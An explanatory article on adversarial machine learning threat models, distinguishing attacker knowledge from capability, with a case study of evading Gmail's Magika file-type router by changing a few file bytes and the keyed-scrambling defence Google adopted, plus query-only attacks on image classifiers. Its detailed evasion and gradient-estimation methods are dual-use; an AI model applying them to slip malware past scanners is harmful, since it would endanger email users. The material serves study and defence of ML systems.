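# Attacker Knowledge and Attacker Capability in Machine Learning: White-Box, Grey-Box and Black-Box Threat Models

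## What an attacker knows and what an attacker can do

In machine learning security, a threat model describes what an attacker wants, what the attacker knows about a system and what the attacker can do to it. The field that studies such attacks, adversarial machine learning, predates today's AI systems. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Researchers usually describe the attacker's knowledge with one of three labels. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. These labels describe only knowledge, but people often read them as a measure of how dangerous the attacker is, which confuses knowing a model with being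 able to do something to it.

### A model with three numbers

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input into an output. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the function, and its architecture is the form of the function, meaning which numbers multiply what and in what order. For example, a lender might score loan applicants on income (a) and existing debt (b), in arbitrary units, using the formula 2a − b − 1, and approve any score of zero or more. An applicant with a = 1 and b = 2 scores −1, so the lender refuses the loan. The architecture is a weighted sum of two inputs plus a constant, and the parameters are 2, −1 and −1. A language model may have billions of parameters in many layers, but the same terms apply.

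The lender set those three numbers by training on a file of past loans, each labelled +1 if the borrower repaid and −1 if not. Training starts with arbitrary values for the parameters and adjusts them until the loss is small. The loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels, here by the squared difference. Each adjustment uses the gradient, a list of slopes that gives how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Suppose training has reached 2, −1 and −1, and the next record in the file is a borrower with a = 1 and b = 2 who repaid. The score is −1, the label is +1 and the loss is 4. The slopes for the three parameters are −4, −8 and −4. Training takes a small step against the slopes. With a step size of one hundredth, the parameters become 2.04, −0.92 and −0.96, and the borrower's score rises from −1 to −0.76.

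An attacker can use the same method in reverse, holding the parameters fixed and changing the input. The slope of the score is 2 for a and −1 for b. A refused applicant who has read the weights therefore knows the smallest change that would get an approval, which is to raise a by 0.4 and lower b by 0.2. This change has a length of 0.447 (1 divided by √5) and brings the score to exactly zero. If the debt is a matter of public record, the applicant can alter only a, which then has to rise by 0.5. If an employer and a credit bureau send both figures straight to the lender, the applicant can't alter either one, so even exact knowledge of the weights doesn't help get the loan.

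A second applicant has never seen the weights, but the lender's website shows a score for any figures she enters. She enters a = 0, b = 0 and gets −1, which is the constant. She enters a = 1, b = 0 and gets 1, so the weight on a is 2. She enters a = 0, b = 1 and gets −2, so the weight on b is −1. After three queries she knows all the parameters. If the site shows only "approved" or "refused", she can hold b at 2 and try values of a between 1 and 2, halving the gap each time. Ten tries place the threshold, 1.5, to within a thousandth. She then knows the change she needs, but no number of yes-or-no answers would give her the exact weights, because a score of 4a − 2b − 2 would lead to the same approvals and refusals as 2a − b − 1.

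### The attacks

What both applicants are attempting is evasion: the attacker alters an input to a finished model so that the model gives a wrong output. Poisoning comes earlier, during training, when the attacker inserts or changes training records. Suppose someone slips records into the lender's file that match the refused applicant and carry the label "repaid". With the step size above, each training step on such a record closes 12 per cent of the gap between score and label, and after six steps the score is above zero. This attacker has not seen a single weight, and the application itself stays as it was. (In practice the honest records pull the parameters back, so the attacker would need more than six.)

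A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give an output the attacker chose when the input carries a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning. In model extraction, the attacker uses a model's answers to work out its parameters or build a copy of it, as the second applicant did on a small scale. A privacy attack reveals facts about the training data. The attacker may want to learn whether a given person's record was in the training set (membership inference), what a record contained, or some property of the whole set, such as the share of women in it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also classifies model extraction as a privacy attack, because the secret in that case is the model.

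### Writing down knowledge

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as a list of four components, θ = (D, X, f, w). D is the training data. X is the feature set, meaning the quantities that the model takes as its input. The learning algorithm, together with the objective it minimises, is f, and w stands for the trained parameters and the settings of the training run. For the lender, D is the file of past loans, X is the pair of income and debt, f is a weighted sum fitted by squared error, and w is 2, −1, −1. A hat over a letter means that the attacker has only limited knowledge of that component, typically a substitute or an estimate. The three levels then look like this:

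- Perfect knowledge, or white-box: (D, X, f, w).
- Limited knowledge, or grey-box: typically (D̂, X, f, ŵ). The attacker knows the features and the kind of algorithm, gathers data from a similar source, perhaps has the target label it, and trains a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target. An attacker who does not know the algorithm either has (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ).
- Zero knowledge, or black-box: (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ).

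An attacker with a surrogate model designs an attack against it, then tries that attack on the real model. If the attack also works there, it has transferred.

The last line of the list has hats rather than blanks because, as Biggio and Roli explain, nobody attacks a system about which they know nothing. Their example is a malware detector that runs a program and watches what it does. Padding a program with instructions that never execute will not affect this detector, so the attacker has to know, or find out, what kind of feature it uses. With images, the features are the pixels. The attacker also knows something about the training data, since a network that sorts animals has been trained on pictures of animals. The second applicant's three queries likewise relied on her already knowing that the score is a weighted sum. Had the lender included a term in a times b, it would have been zero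 at all three of her test points, and her model would have been wrong even though her three numbers were correct.

### Writing down capability

Biggio and Roli treat capability separately, in two parts. The first is influence, meaning whether the attacker can manipulate both training and test data or only test data. The second is the set of constraints on the manipulation. A malware author, for example, may rewrite a program in any way that leaves it able to do its damage. Biggio and Roli write Φ for the set of permitted modifications. The refused applicant's problem is then to find the smallest change δ to the original application x such that x + δ scores at least zero and belongs to Φ(x).

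The formula separates knowledge, θ, which affects how well the attacker can solve the problem, from capability, Φ, which determines which solutions are available. In all three versions of the refused applicant's case, the attacker had perfect knowledge, so θ stayed the same. Only Φ changed, from the whole plane to a line to a single point, where the attacker had no solution to find.

Vassilev and colleagues give a finer list, for models that classify or predict. They name six capabilities:

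- Training data control: the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training records.
- Model control: the attacker changes the parameters, for example by building a trigger into the model or by sending false updates in federated learning, where many participants train one model together. A clerk at the lender who overwrites the constant −1 with 0 has this capability, and gets the refused applicant approved.
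- Testing data control: the attacker alters the inputs that reach the finished model.
- Label limit: a restriction on the attacker's control over training labels. In clean-label poisoning the attacker supplies the records and somebody else labels them.
- Source code control: the attacker modifies the code of the learning algorithm, including its random number generator or the third-party libraries it relies on, which are often open source.
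- Query access: the attacker submits inputs and receives labels or confidence scores.

The list is a little uneven, because label limit is a restriction on a capability. It is still useful to include, because if the lender fills in "repaid" from its own accounts, an attacker poisoning the loan file needs borrowers who really do repay. Query access gives the attacker only information, so it is the clearest example on the list of a capability turning into knowledge, as it did with the second applicant's three queries.

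Different attacks require different capabilities. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data, because the attacker has to plant the trigger and later present it (an attacker can also insert a backdoor by controlling the source code). Query access alone is enough for some privacy attacks and for energy-latency attacks, which aim to disrupt service to other users.

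Below the list they add that an attacker who cannot modify the data, the code or the parameters may still find access to them crucial, because it makes stronger white-box attacks possible. Knowledge alone can be enough for a privacy attack, whereas the applicant who knew every weight could do nothing because evasion requires something the attacker can change. Suppose someone knows the lender's weights, knows that a neighbour's income figure is 1, and hears that the neighbour scored −1. Since b = 2a − 1 − score, they can work out that the neighbour's debt is 2 without altering anything or sending a query.

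### Four meanings of grey-box

Vassilev and colleagues treat grey-box as a range of attacker knowledge. The attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model and its parameters but not the training data. Other common assumptions are that the attacker knows the feature representation and has data with the same distribution as the training set. Vassilev and colleagues point to the FAIL model, a framework by Suciu and colleagues, for classifying these cases. Many authors instead use "grey-box" for a single point in the range, and they choose different points.

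To test defences, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the grey-box attacker the features, architecture, parameters and training data, and withholds only the defence. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (Kotyan, 2023), a student's term project, gives the grey-box attacker the architecture, the parameters of some layers, or both. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) gives the attacker query access, the structure of the training data and some of its records.

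The fourth version comes from *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025). The target is a language model that has been fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower dataset, here conversations between patients and doctors. The attacker wants to know, for example, what share of the patients were women. The attacker can query the model, knows the fine-tuning procedure (the starting model, the method and the instruction template) and the size of the dataset, and holds a similar dataset that differs only in how common the property is. The attacker can then repeat the fine-tuning many times on data with known shares of women, record how often certain words appear in each model's output, and fit a rule that uses the target's word frequencies to estimate the share of women in its fine-tuning data.

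| Source | What the grey-box attacker has | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ramirez and colleagues | Features, architecture, parameters, training data | Knowledge of the defence |
| Kotyan | Architecture, some layers' parameters, or both | The rest of the model |
| Wu and Cao | Query access, structure of the training data, part of its records | Parameters, the remaining records |
| Huang and colleagues | Query access, fine-tuning procedure, dataset size, a similar dataset | Fine-tuned parameters, the actual dataset |

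Each definition seems to give the attacker whatever that paper's experiment required, which is reasonable within one paper but confusing when comparing several. The attacker in the first row has all the target's weights and the attackers in the last two rows have none of them, so a success rate for "a grey-box attack" means very little unless the author lists what the attacker had.

The neighbouring labels are used inconsistently too. Someone who downloads an open-weight language model has its weights but has usually never seen its training data. By the examples of Vassilev and colleagues, this person is a grey-box attacker because the training data is missing. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning*, would call the same person white-box, because they require only knowledge of the model's structure and parameters. Wu and Cao allow a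 black-box attacker some general information, such as the type of model, which comes close to what Kotyan would call grey-box. Wu and Cao also complain that some studies of membership inference claim a black-box setting but use a grey-box one.

Wu and Cao's own white-box definition is also a problem because it includes the full training set. They conclude that white-box membership inference is impractical as an attack on a real system, since an attacker who holds the training set has no need to infer who is in it. That conclusion follows from their definition, but an attacker who has the parameters and not the data would still have reason to infer membership. It is clearer to define white-box as full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and to say separately whether the attacker also has the training data and knows the defences.

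### One scale or several

The labels for knowledge are already loose, and including capability in them makes the problem worse. Li and colleagues explicitly combine the two, defining capability as the information attackers have together with the actions they can perform. They rank capability from weak to strong. The weakest attacker sees only the model's final labels and can revise test data. Next come access to the model's confidence scores, access to its parameters and training data, and the power to modify training data. The strongest attacker can modify the model's parameters. Li and colleagues add that knowledge and ability are closely related because ability usually determines knowledge.

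The ladder is partly right, since someone who can modify a parameter file can generally read it, and someone who can send enough queries may work out what is in it. But a single ladder implies that anyone on one rung also has everything below it, when an attacker can have a lot of knowledge and little capability, or the reverse. The applicant who knows the weights but can alter neither figure is on the third rung, yet the loan goes to the applicant on the first, who sees only "approved" or "refused" but can alter her income figure. Ramirez and colleagues describe a counterexample higher up the ladder. An attacker sends a spam filter ordinary-looking emails from a blacklisted address. The filter labels them as spam because of the address and later trains on them, so it learns to associate ordinary language with spam. The attacker has influenced the training data with very little knowledge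 of the filter and without control of the labels, though the blacklist made the labels easy to predict.

*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of attackers who collude, describes an attacker more carefully, using seven separate entries. The entry for knowledge of the model ranges from none through black-box and grey-box to white-box, and notes whether the attacker sees only a label, the top few scores or all of them. Knowledge of the data is graded by how far the attacker's own data overlaps with the training set. The number of queries (none, one, a fixed budget or unlimited) has its own entry, as do the attacker's role and objective. "Capability" here means conduct. An "honest-but-curious" attacker follows the prescribed procedure and uses whatever is visible, while a malicious one departs from the procedure.

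The last entry is whether the attacker is adaptive, which is another term used inconsistently. In machine learning, an adaptive attacker is usually one who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Duddu and colleagues follow the older usage from computer security, in which an adaptive attacker adjusts each query based on earlier answers, and they assume the attacker knows the defence.

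Keeping the entries separate lets them study a case that a single scale cannot represent, in which one attacker obtains the knowledge and another uses it. In one experiment, both attackers begin with black-box access to a face classifier. The second wants to tell whether a group, such as men, made up 45 or 55 per cent of the training set, and practises on shadow models, which are stand-ins trained on data with a known share of that group. With shadow models trained independently of the target, the guess was right 70 per cent of the time on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points over five runs. When the first attacker supplied shadow models extracted from the target by queries, accuracy rose to 99 per cent with the target's own architecture and 98 per cent with a different one. On a second set of faces, with race as the attribute, accuracy rose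 from 55 per cent to 93 and 91.5 per cent respectively.

Sharing information helped less in another test, where the first attacker used white-box access to reconstruct training records and passed them to the second. The score for inferring a sensitive attribute from CelebA photographs rose from about 69 to 74, where 50 is guessing. For membership inference, the benefit grew as the share of reconstructed records in the second attacker's data rose to half, but was smaller at three quarters. Duddu and colleagues suggest this may be because errors in the reconstructions add up.

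They also work out that the second attacker doesn't need a partner to extract models if it has white-box access, which already supplies what extraction would have provided. Grey-box access, which they define as knowing only the architecture and the training configuration, reduces the need for a partner but doesn't remove it.

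## Gmail's file classifier, whose weights were public

For a time, anyone could download the exact weights of Magika, a neural network that Gmail used in checking attachments for malware. Magika identifies a file's type from its contents. Google published it in February 2024 and ran the same model in production. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) worked out what an attacker could do with those weights. The attacker in their study can only attach a file to an email, and can't change Gmail's model or its training data. They then worked with Google engineers on a defence that hid part of the model but still let attackers send any file they liked. The study therefore measures how much knowledge helps an attacker whose capability stays the same.

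### How Gmail routes an attachment

Gmail handles too many files to run its most advanced malware scanners on all of them. Nasr and colleagues describe three stages. A fast scanner first looks for signatures, which are obvious features of known malware. If it finds none, a router identifies the file's type and sends it to a slower scanner built for that type, such as PDFs or Windows programs. If the router mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the file goes to a scanner that isn't designed to find malware in PDFs. An attacker who fools the router therefore avoids the much harder task of fooling the PDF scanner.

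Magika is one of Gmail's routers, alongside older tools that rely on handwritten rules. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues trained the model on 24 million files of 113 types (*Magika*, 2024). The files came from GitHub, a code-hosting site, and VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. On files held back from training, the model achieved an average F1 score of 99 per cent. F1 combines how often the model is right when it assigns a type with the share of that type's files it finds.

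The model is small, with about 1 MB of weights. Its input is only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end, and its output is a probability for each file type. Magika reports the most likely type among those that reach a confidence threshold, or a generic "text" or "unknown" if none does. The fixed input size keeps the model fast on large files, but it also means that an attacker can ignore the rest of the file.

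Magika improved Gmail's security. Google's *Magika* (2024), which announced the model's public release, reports that the model routed hundreds of billions of files a week from Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing, and that its accuracy let Google scan 11 per cent more files with specialised scanners for malicious documents. Fratantonio and colleagues, who designed Magika, warned that because the model was open source, attackers might make small changes to a file that make the model misidentify its type. They thought it might be difficult to automate such changes and keep the file working.

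### Attacking with the weights in hand

The public weights are most useful to an attacker if Gmail uses the same ones. Nasr and colleagues hypothesised that it did, sent several samples through Gmail with the Gmail team's permission, and saw behaviour similar to the public model's. Similar behaviour alone can't prove that the parameters are identical, but the paper also states that they were when the researchers disclosed the attack, and several of the researchers, including Fratantonio, had built Magika at Google. An outsider would have had only Gmail's behaviour as evidence, though one successful attack would have been enough for practical purposes.

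In Biggio and Roli's notation, this attacker knows which bytes the model uses (X), how it learns (f) and what its parameters are (w). The attacker doesn't have the original training files but can collect similar ones. The permitted changes (Φ) are those after which the file still opens in the right program and does its damage.

A neural network's slopes, unlike those of the lender's formula, are reliable only close to the current input, and a byte can't move by a tiny amount because it is a whole number from 0 to 255. Nasr and colleagues therefore adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou and colleagues had designed to find text that changes a language model's response when added to a user's request. The gradient gives a shortlist of bytes that are likely to matter. The attacker tries candidate changes to these bytes on their own copy of the public model, keeps the change that brings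 the model closest to a mistake, and repeats. They send nothing to Gmail until the file is finished.

The first test ignored whether the altered files still worked. Changing five bytes per file made Magika misidentify 90 per cent of 1,130 files, ten of each type. Five bytes are about 0.3 per cent of the model's input, which is in line with attacks on other classifiers, though they are a far smaller share of a file of several megabytes.

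The second test allowed only changes that kept the file valid. Most formats contain bytes that programs ignore when opening the file, such as comments and metadata, and Nasr and colleagues found that most common binary formats can hold more than 1,000 of them within the first 2,048 bytes. On seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, changing 13 bytes evaded Magika in 90 per cent of cases. With no limit on the number of changed bytes, the attack always succeeded. Fratantonio and colleagues had hoped that the need to keep the file working might hinder attackers, but it was a weak obstacle because the formats can hold so many ignored bytes.

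The 90 per cent success rate is against Magika alone, and an attack on Gmail must get past other checks. Gmail also uses file extensions. It blocks some outright, and it appears to send any file ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. To test the whole pipeline, Nasr and colleagues sent one malicious PDF between two accounts of their own. The file had no extension, common antivirus scanners did not detect it, and the changes to it also fooled the older file-type tools. Gmail delivered it, and it opened normally on Ubuntu Linux, though the missing extension might have caused problems on other systems. The test showed that the attack was possible, but one file is not enough to estimate how much malware would get through. *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, a set of slides on Google's security research, describes further layers in Gmail: multiple scanners,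 a decision engine that uses their results, and sandboxes for extra checks when needed.

### Secrets that an attacker can imitate

Gmail can't stop people from attaching files, so Nasr and colleagues looked for a defence that limits what the attacker knows. In the new setting, Google keeps the public model available but runs a private one in Gmail. The attacker has the public architecture and training code, can gather similar training files, and knows how the defence works apart from its random choices and secret values. Nasr and colleagues call this attacker black-box, though it would be grey-box under most of the definitions discussed earlier.

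The simplest thing for Google to keep secret is the weights. It could train Magika again from a different random starting point and use the new copy in Gmail. An attack that changed ten bytes and was designed on a single substitute model then worked only 35 per cent of the time. But an attacker can train more substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them. Such changes tend to exploit something all the substitutes have learned, which the private model has probably learned too. As the number of substitutes grew, the attack became almost as effective as one designed on the private model itself. An attacker with the training code, similar data and enough computing power had little need for the real weights. Giving the private model a different architecture helped the defence somewhat, but using substitutes with varied architectures made the attack stronger again.

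Google could also hide which parts of the file the private model uses. Nasr and colleagues shifted the three segments by secret amounts, up to a few hundred bytes, and changed their lengths while keeping the total at 1,536. This made a single substitute much less useful. With as many as 4,096 substitutes, each trained on randomly chosen segments, the success rate rose above 90 per cent. Like the second loan applicant, an attacker could instead use queries to get the missing knowledge. Sending probe files to the deployed system and narrowing down the segments from its classifications would take less computing than training so many substitutes.

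Similarity unpairing, a method by Hong and colleagues, changes the public model instead. The defender fine-tunes it so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's, with little effect on accuracy. An attacker who knows this can fine-tune substitute models the same way, and with enough of them the attack becomes effective again.

Nasr and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds attacked files with their correct labels to the training set and so doesn't depend on secrecy alone. It helped only against changes no larger than those in training, and attacks that made larger changes succeeded almost every time. It also lowered accuracy from 99 to 97 per cent when the training attacks changed ten bytes, and to below 90 per cent when they changed fifteen. Google routes hundreds of billions of files a week, so even a small drop affects a very large number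 of them.

### Scrambling the input with a key

The defence that Google adopted scrambles the input with a secret key before the model receives it. It uses part of AES, a standard cipher that puts each 16-byte block through several rounds of substitution and mixing. The 1,536 bytes make 96 blocks. Under full encryption, changing one bit would produce a completely different block, which would make the model far too sensitive. Nasr and colleagues therefore use a single round and train the private model on the scrambled bytes. They scramble each block separately, so the same 16 bytes always give the same result. Two PDFs that start with the same blocks still match there after scrambling, and the model can learn the new pattern. When the researchers chained the blocks, so that each one affected the next, the model's accuracy fell sharply.

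In Biggio and Roli's terms, retraining hides w, and the key hides part of X. The attacker may know which bytes the model uses, but not the values it receives. Anyone training a substitute now has to guess the key, and since an AES key has at least 128 bits, a few hundred guesses cover almost none of the possible keys.

Nasr and colleagues tested this defence against an attacker with 512 substitute models, each with its own key and random starting point, who looked for changes that fooled all of them. Changing 50 bytes fooled the defended model only 20 per cent of the time. The closest comparison is the first test, which used the same 1,130 files and in which changing five bytes fooled the public model 90 per cent of the time. Some of the attacks that still succeeded may not have relied on transfer, because heavy alteration alone can make a model misclassify a file.

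This attacker needs a lot of computing power. Training the original Magika took Fratantonio and colleagues almost seven days on a machine with one graphics card. At that pace, training 512 substitutes on the same machine would take more than nine years. But Magika's accuracy was already very high after the first few passes through the data, so an attacker could stop training each one much earlier.

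The burden on the defender is smaller. Nasr and colleagues report that one round of AES doesn't heavily affect the model's accuracy, but further rounds reduce it significantly. They show the losses in a graph without stating a figure for one round, so an exact comparison with adversarial training is difficult. The defense adds less than a microsecond per file.

Researchers had tried secret keys on image classifiers before. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) includes tests against attackers who assume a key, combine 30 different keys or train a substitute. Such a defence works only while the key stays secret, so the white-box attacker in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models* (2022) also has the key. The same limit applies to Gmail's defence. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full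 access to the system could still succeed.

An attacker without the key can still use query attacks, which adapt a file according to how the deployed system responds, because people can still send attachments and see what arrives. Nasr and colleagues say that attacking the target directly can succeed more often than transferring an attack from another model, and that a search with a large enough budget can bypass the defence. Attacks designed on entirely unrelated models might also transfer to the defended model, and enough random changes to a file can fool it.

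That last weakness matters because a malware author can easily change 50 bytes. An image attack has to leave the picture looking the same to a person, but nobody inspects the bytes of a PDF, and most common formats have room for more than 1,000 changes. Nasr and colleagues accept that the number of bytes doesn't fully capture an attacker's effort. Their result is better evidence of how much less the public model now helps an attacker than of how hard the private model is to fool. They are also unsure whether the method would work for other tasks. File types have very different patterns, which may be why the model can still tell them apart after scrambling, and a model for a harder task might lose much more accuracy.

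### Publishing a model that is in use

Nasr and colleagues accept that releasing Magika may have made attacks easier, but argue that it also let researchers study a real system and develop better defences. They say that access to the public version gives an attacker no advantage if the private version has a defence like theirs. Their experiments can't support so strong a claim, since they tested particular transfer attacks with a limited number of substitute models. Their aim was more modest. They wanted to make Magika hard enough to attack that it was no longer the weakest part of the pipeline.

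The researchers' main evidence for the benefits of openness is their own study. Public weights would have let an outsider design the same attack, but the researchers also had test files from Magika's developers, permission from the Gmail team and help from Google engineers in deploying a fix. An outsider who found the weakness would have had to report it and rely on Google for the rest.

Google still publishes Magika. Its *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports more than a million downloads a month and describes a version that recognises more than 200 file types. The model in Gmail now differs from the public one. Nasr and colleagues released the code for the defence alongside the public model, because its protection depends on the key, not on hiding the method. They withheld their attack code to keep it out of real malware campaigns, though universities can request it.

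## Image classifiers attacked only through queries

An attacker trying to fool Gmail's file classifier could start from a public copy of the model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that an attacker without a copy could train a useful stand-in from the target's answers. Their targets were image classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. The attacker could send any image and see the label returned, but didn't know the architecture or parameters and had no large training set. They describe the work as the first practical demonstration of such an attack on a remotely hosted neural network.

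### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

MetaMind let customers upload data and trained a network on it automatically. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and got a classifier with an accuracy of 95 per cent. MetaMind didn't show them its architecture or parameters. They then attacked it as an outsider would, in five steps:

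1. Collect a few seed images. One seed set had 150 images from the part of MNIST that they had not uploaded. The other had 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad.
2. Send the images to the target and record the labels.
3. Train a surrogate network on the labelled images. The attacker has to guess an architecture, but knows that the task is to classify images and can pick a type of network that suits it.
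4. Use the surrogate's gradient to find which way each pixel must move to raise the surrogate's score for the label the target gave. Move every pixel a tenth of the way from black to white in that direction, and add the result to the set as a new image.
5. Go back to the second step with the larger set.

In the fourth step, the attacker chooses which images to send to the target. Papernot and colleagues had also tried sending random noise, but the surrogates failed to learn from the resulting labels. Moving along the gradient produces images on which the output is likely to vary, and these give more information about the target's boundaries between digits.

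Each round doubles the set, so six rounds turn the 100 trackpad digits into 6,400 images, each labelled with one query. By the same formula, the 150 MNIST images need 9,600 queries. The finished surrogates were poor classifiers. The one built from the trackpad digits was 67 per cent accurate, and the one built from the MNIST images was 81 per cent accurate.

The surrogates were still good enough for designing attacks on MetaMind's classifier. Papernot and colleagues applied a white-box attack to them called the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. When each pixel changed by 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24 per cent of 10,000 images designed on the MNIST-seeded surrogate and 78.72 per cent of those designed on the trackpad-seeded one.

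800 queries were enough to attack the Amazon and Google models. The surrogate this time was a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and converts the sums to probabilities. Amazon's model mislabelled 96.19 per cent of the altered images and Google's 88.94 per cent. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was also a logistic regression, which helps explain the result. With a neural-network surrogate and the same number of queries, Amazon's model mislabelled only 87.44 per cent. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the distinction between attacks that transfer between models of the same type and attacks that transfer between models of different types. Both kinds of transfer are possible, but using a surrogate of the same type helped here.

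The attack achieved these success rates under favourable conditions. Any wrong label counted as a success. A change of 0.3 is large, though people can still read the digits. The altered images came from the same collection as the target's training data. Against a traffic-sign classifier that the researchers trained themselves, which was a harder task, changes of the same size succeeded 64 to 69 per cent of the time, and the attacker needed 500 or 1,000 seed images. In one of the researchers' comparisons, success ranged from 43 to 76 per cent across nine surrogate architectures, and the best surrogate had the same architecture as the target, although Papernot and colleagues say that the surrogate's architecture matters little.

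### When the interface returns scores

An attacker can also estimate the target's gradient directly, without a surrogate, if the interface returns scores. The simplest method is finite differences, in which the attacker changes one input value slightly, records how far the score moves, and repeats this for every value, as the second loan applicant did. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, so one estimate takes 150,529 queries, including one for the unaltered image. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) calculates the number for an image of 299 by 299 pixels when each value is both raised and lowered slightly. One gradient then takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. The ZOO attack reduces the number of queries by updating a few values at a time, starting with those most likely to matter.

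Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, test random directions instead of single pixels. Let P be the target's score for the class the attacker wants, x the image, and each uᵢ a pattern of random noise covering the whole image. The estimated gradient is

g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

where n is the number of patterns and σ is a small number that keeps the noise faint. If adding a pattern gives a higher score than subtracting it, the pattern enters the sum with a positive weight, and otherwise with a negative one. The result is much rougher than a full estimate, but the attacker only needs a direction that raises the score. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy versions of the image for each estimate.

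They tried the attack on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and restricted what the attacker could see. Unlike Papernot and colleagues, they picked a wrong class at random for each photograph and counted the attack as a success only if the network chose that class. The attack could change each colour value by at most 5 per cent of its range.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries per image |
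|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

An attacker who sees only the top label's score can't at first see a score for the class they want, because that class isn't at the top. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start with a picture that already belongs to that class, such as a dog, and gradually move it towards the original photograph while keeping "dog" as the top label. If the classifier returns no score at all, they create a substitute by adding random noise to the image 50 times and counting how often the label is still "dog". Each substitute score takes 50 queries, and the median number of queries for the whole attack rises by a similar factor, about 54.

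All three attackers would normally count as black-box, but their attacks differ greatly in cost and time. Ilyas and colleagues give a price of $2.40 per thousand queries for one commercial image service. At that rate, the median attack on one image would cost about $28 if the attacker sees all the scores, $119 if they see only the top score and $6,480 if they see only the label. According to *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that speed, the three attacks would take about six minutes, 28 minutes and 25 hours.

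Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google's service, which returned a varying number of labels with scores that weren't probabilities. Allowing changes of up to 10 per cent, they altered a photograph of skiers so that the top label was "dog". As with the PDF sent through Gmail, one success isn't enough to estimate how often the attack would work.

Later score-based attacks did not use gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with its colours shifted up or down by the maximum allowed. It then picks a square at random, shifts its colours in the same way, and keeps the change if it narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest. The squares get smaller as the search continues. On three ImageNet networks, when any wrong label counted as success, the attack needed 1.8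 to 3 times fewer queries than the previous leading attack. It also works against some defences that hide a model's gradients.

### When the interface returns only a label

A label is hard to use because it usually stays the same when the image changes slightly. A small change affects the label only at the decision boundary, where the target switches from one label to another, so Chen, Jordan and Wainwright keep their attack on that boundary.

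They begin with an image that already gets a wrong label. Moving in a straight line between this image and the original, they halve the gap repeatedly until they reach the boundary, much as the loan applicant located the lender's threshold. Next, they add many small random patterns to the boundary image and query each one. With φ equal to +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if it is correct again, the estimated gradient is

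(1 / B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

where B is the number of patterns, each u_b is one of them and δ is their size. Patterns that keep the wrong label count for a direction and the rest count against it. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the average estimate points in the true direction of the gradient as δ shrinks to zero. The attacker takes a step that way, further into the territory of the wrong label, then halves back towards the original to find a closer point on the boundary. After enough rounds the altered image looks almost the same as the original.

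An earlier label-only method, the Boundary Attack, also made random moves along the boundary but discarded those after which the classifier no longer gave the wrong label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's attack uses the results of those moves too, which is one reason it needs fewer queries.

Even with better methods, labels remain much less useful to attackers than scores. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reports that with a limit of 10,000 queries, the leading label-only attack succeeded 20 per cent of the time, while attacks with access to every score almost always succeeded.

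### When the attacker cannot query at all

A malware author may have no way to test a file on a victim's scanner before sending it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call this a "no-box" setting. The attacker must rely on transfer from surrogate models trained without the target's outputs. Ilyas and colleagues cite an attack on Clarifai, a commercial image service, in which another team designed altered images against several ImageNet models together, without querying Clarifai. Only 18 per cent of the images meant to be classified as a chosen class worked.

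The attacker has to guess how the victim trained the model. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) faced this problem when they tried to test the models of large technology companies and did not know what data to train a surrogate on. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, they studied three ways a surrogate can differ from its target: the source of the training data, the architecture, and the balance between the classes. Each can match or not, which gives eight cases, and a real attacker usually can't tell which one applies. For tasks such as telling cats from dogs, they built one dataset from Bing image searches and another from Google's, and trained three architectures at four levels of balance. In about 13,000 tests, mismatches of all three kinds made attacks noticeably less successful.

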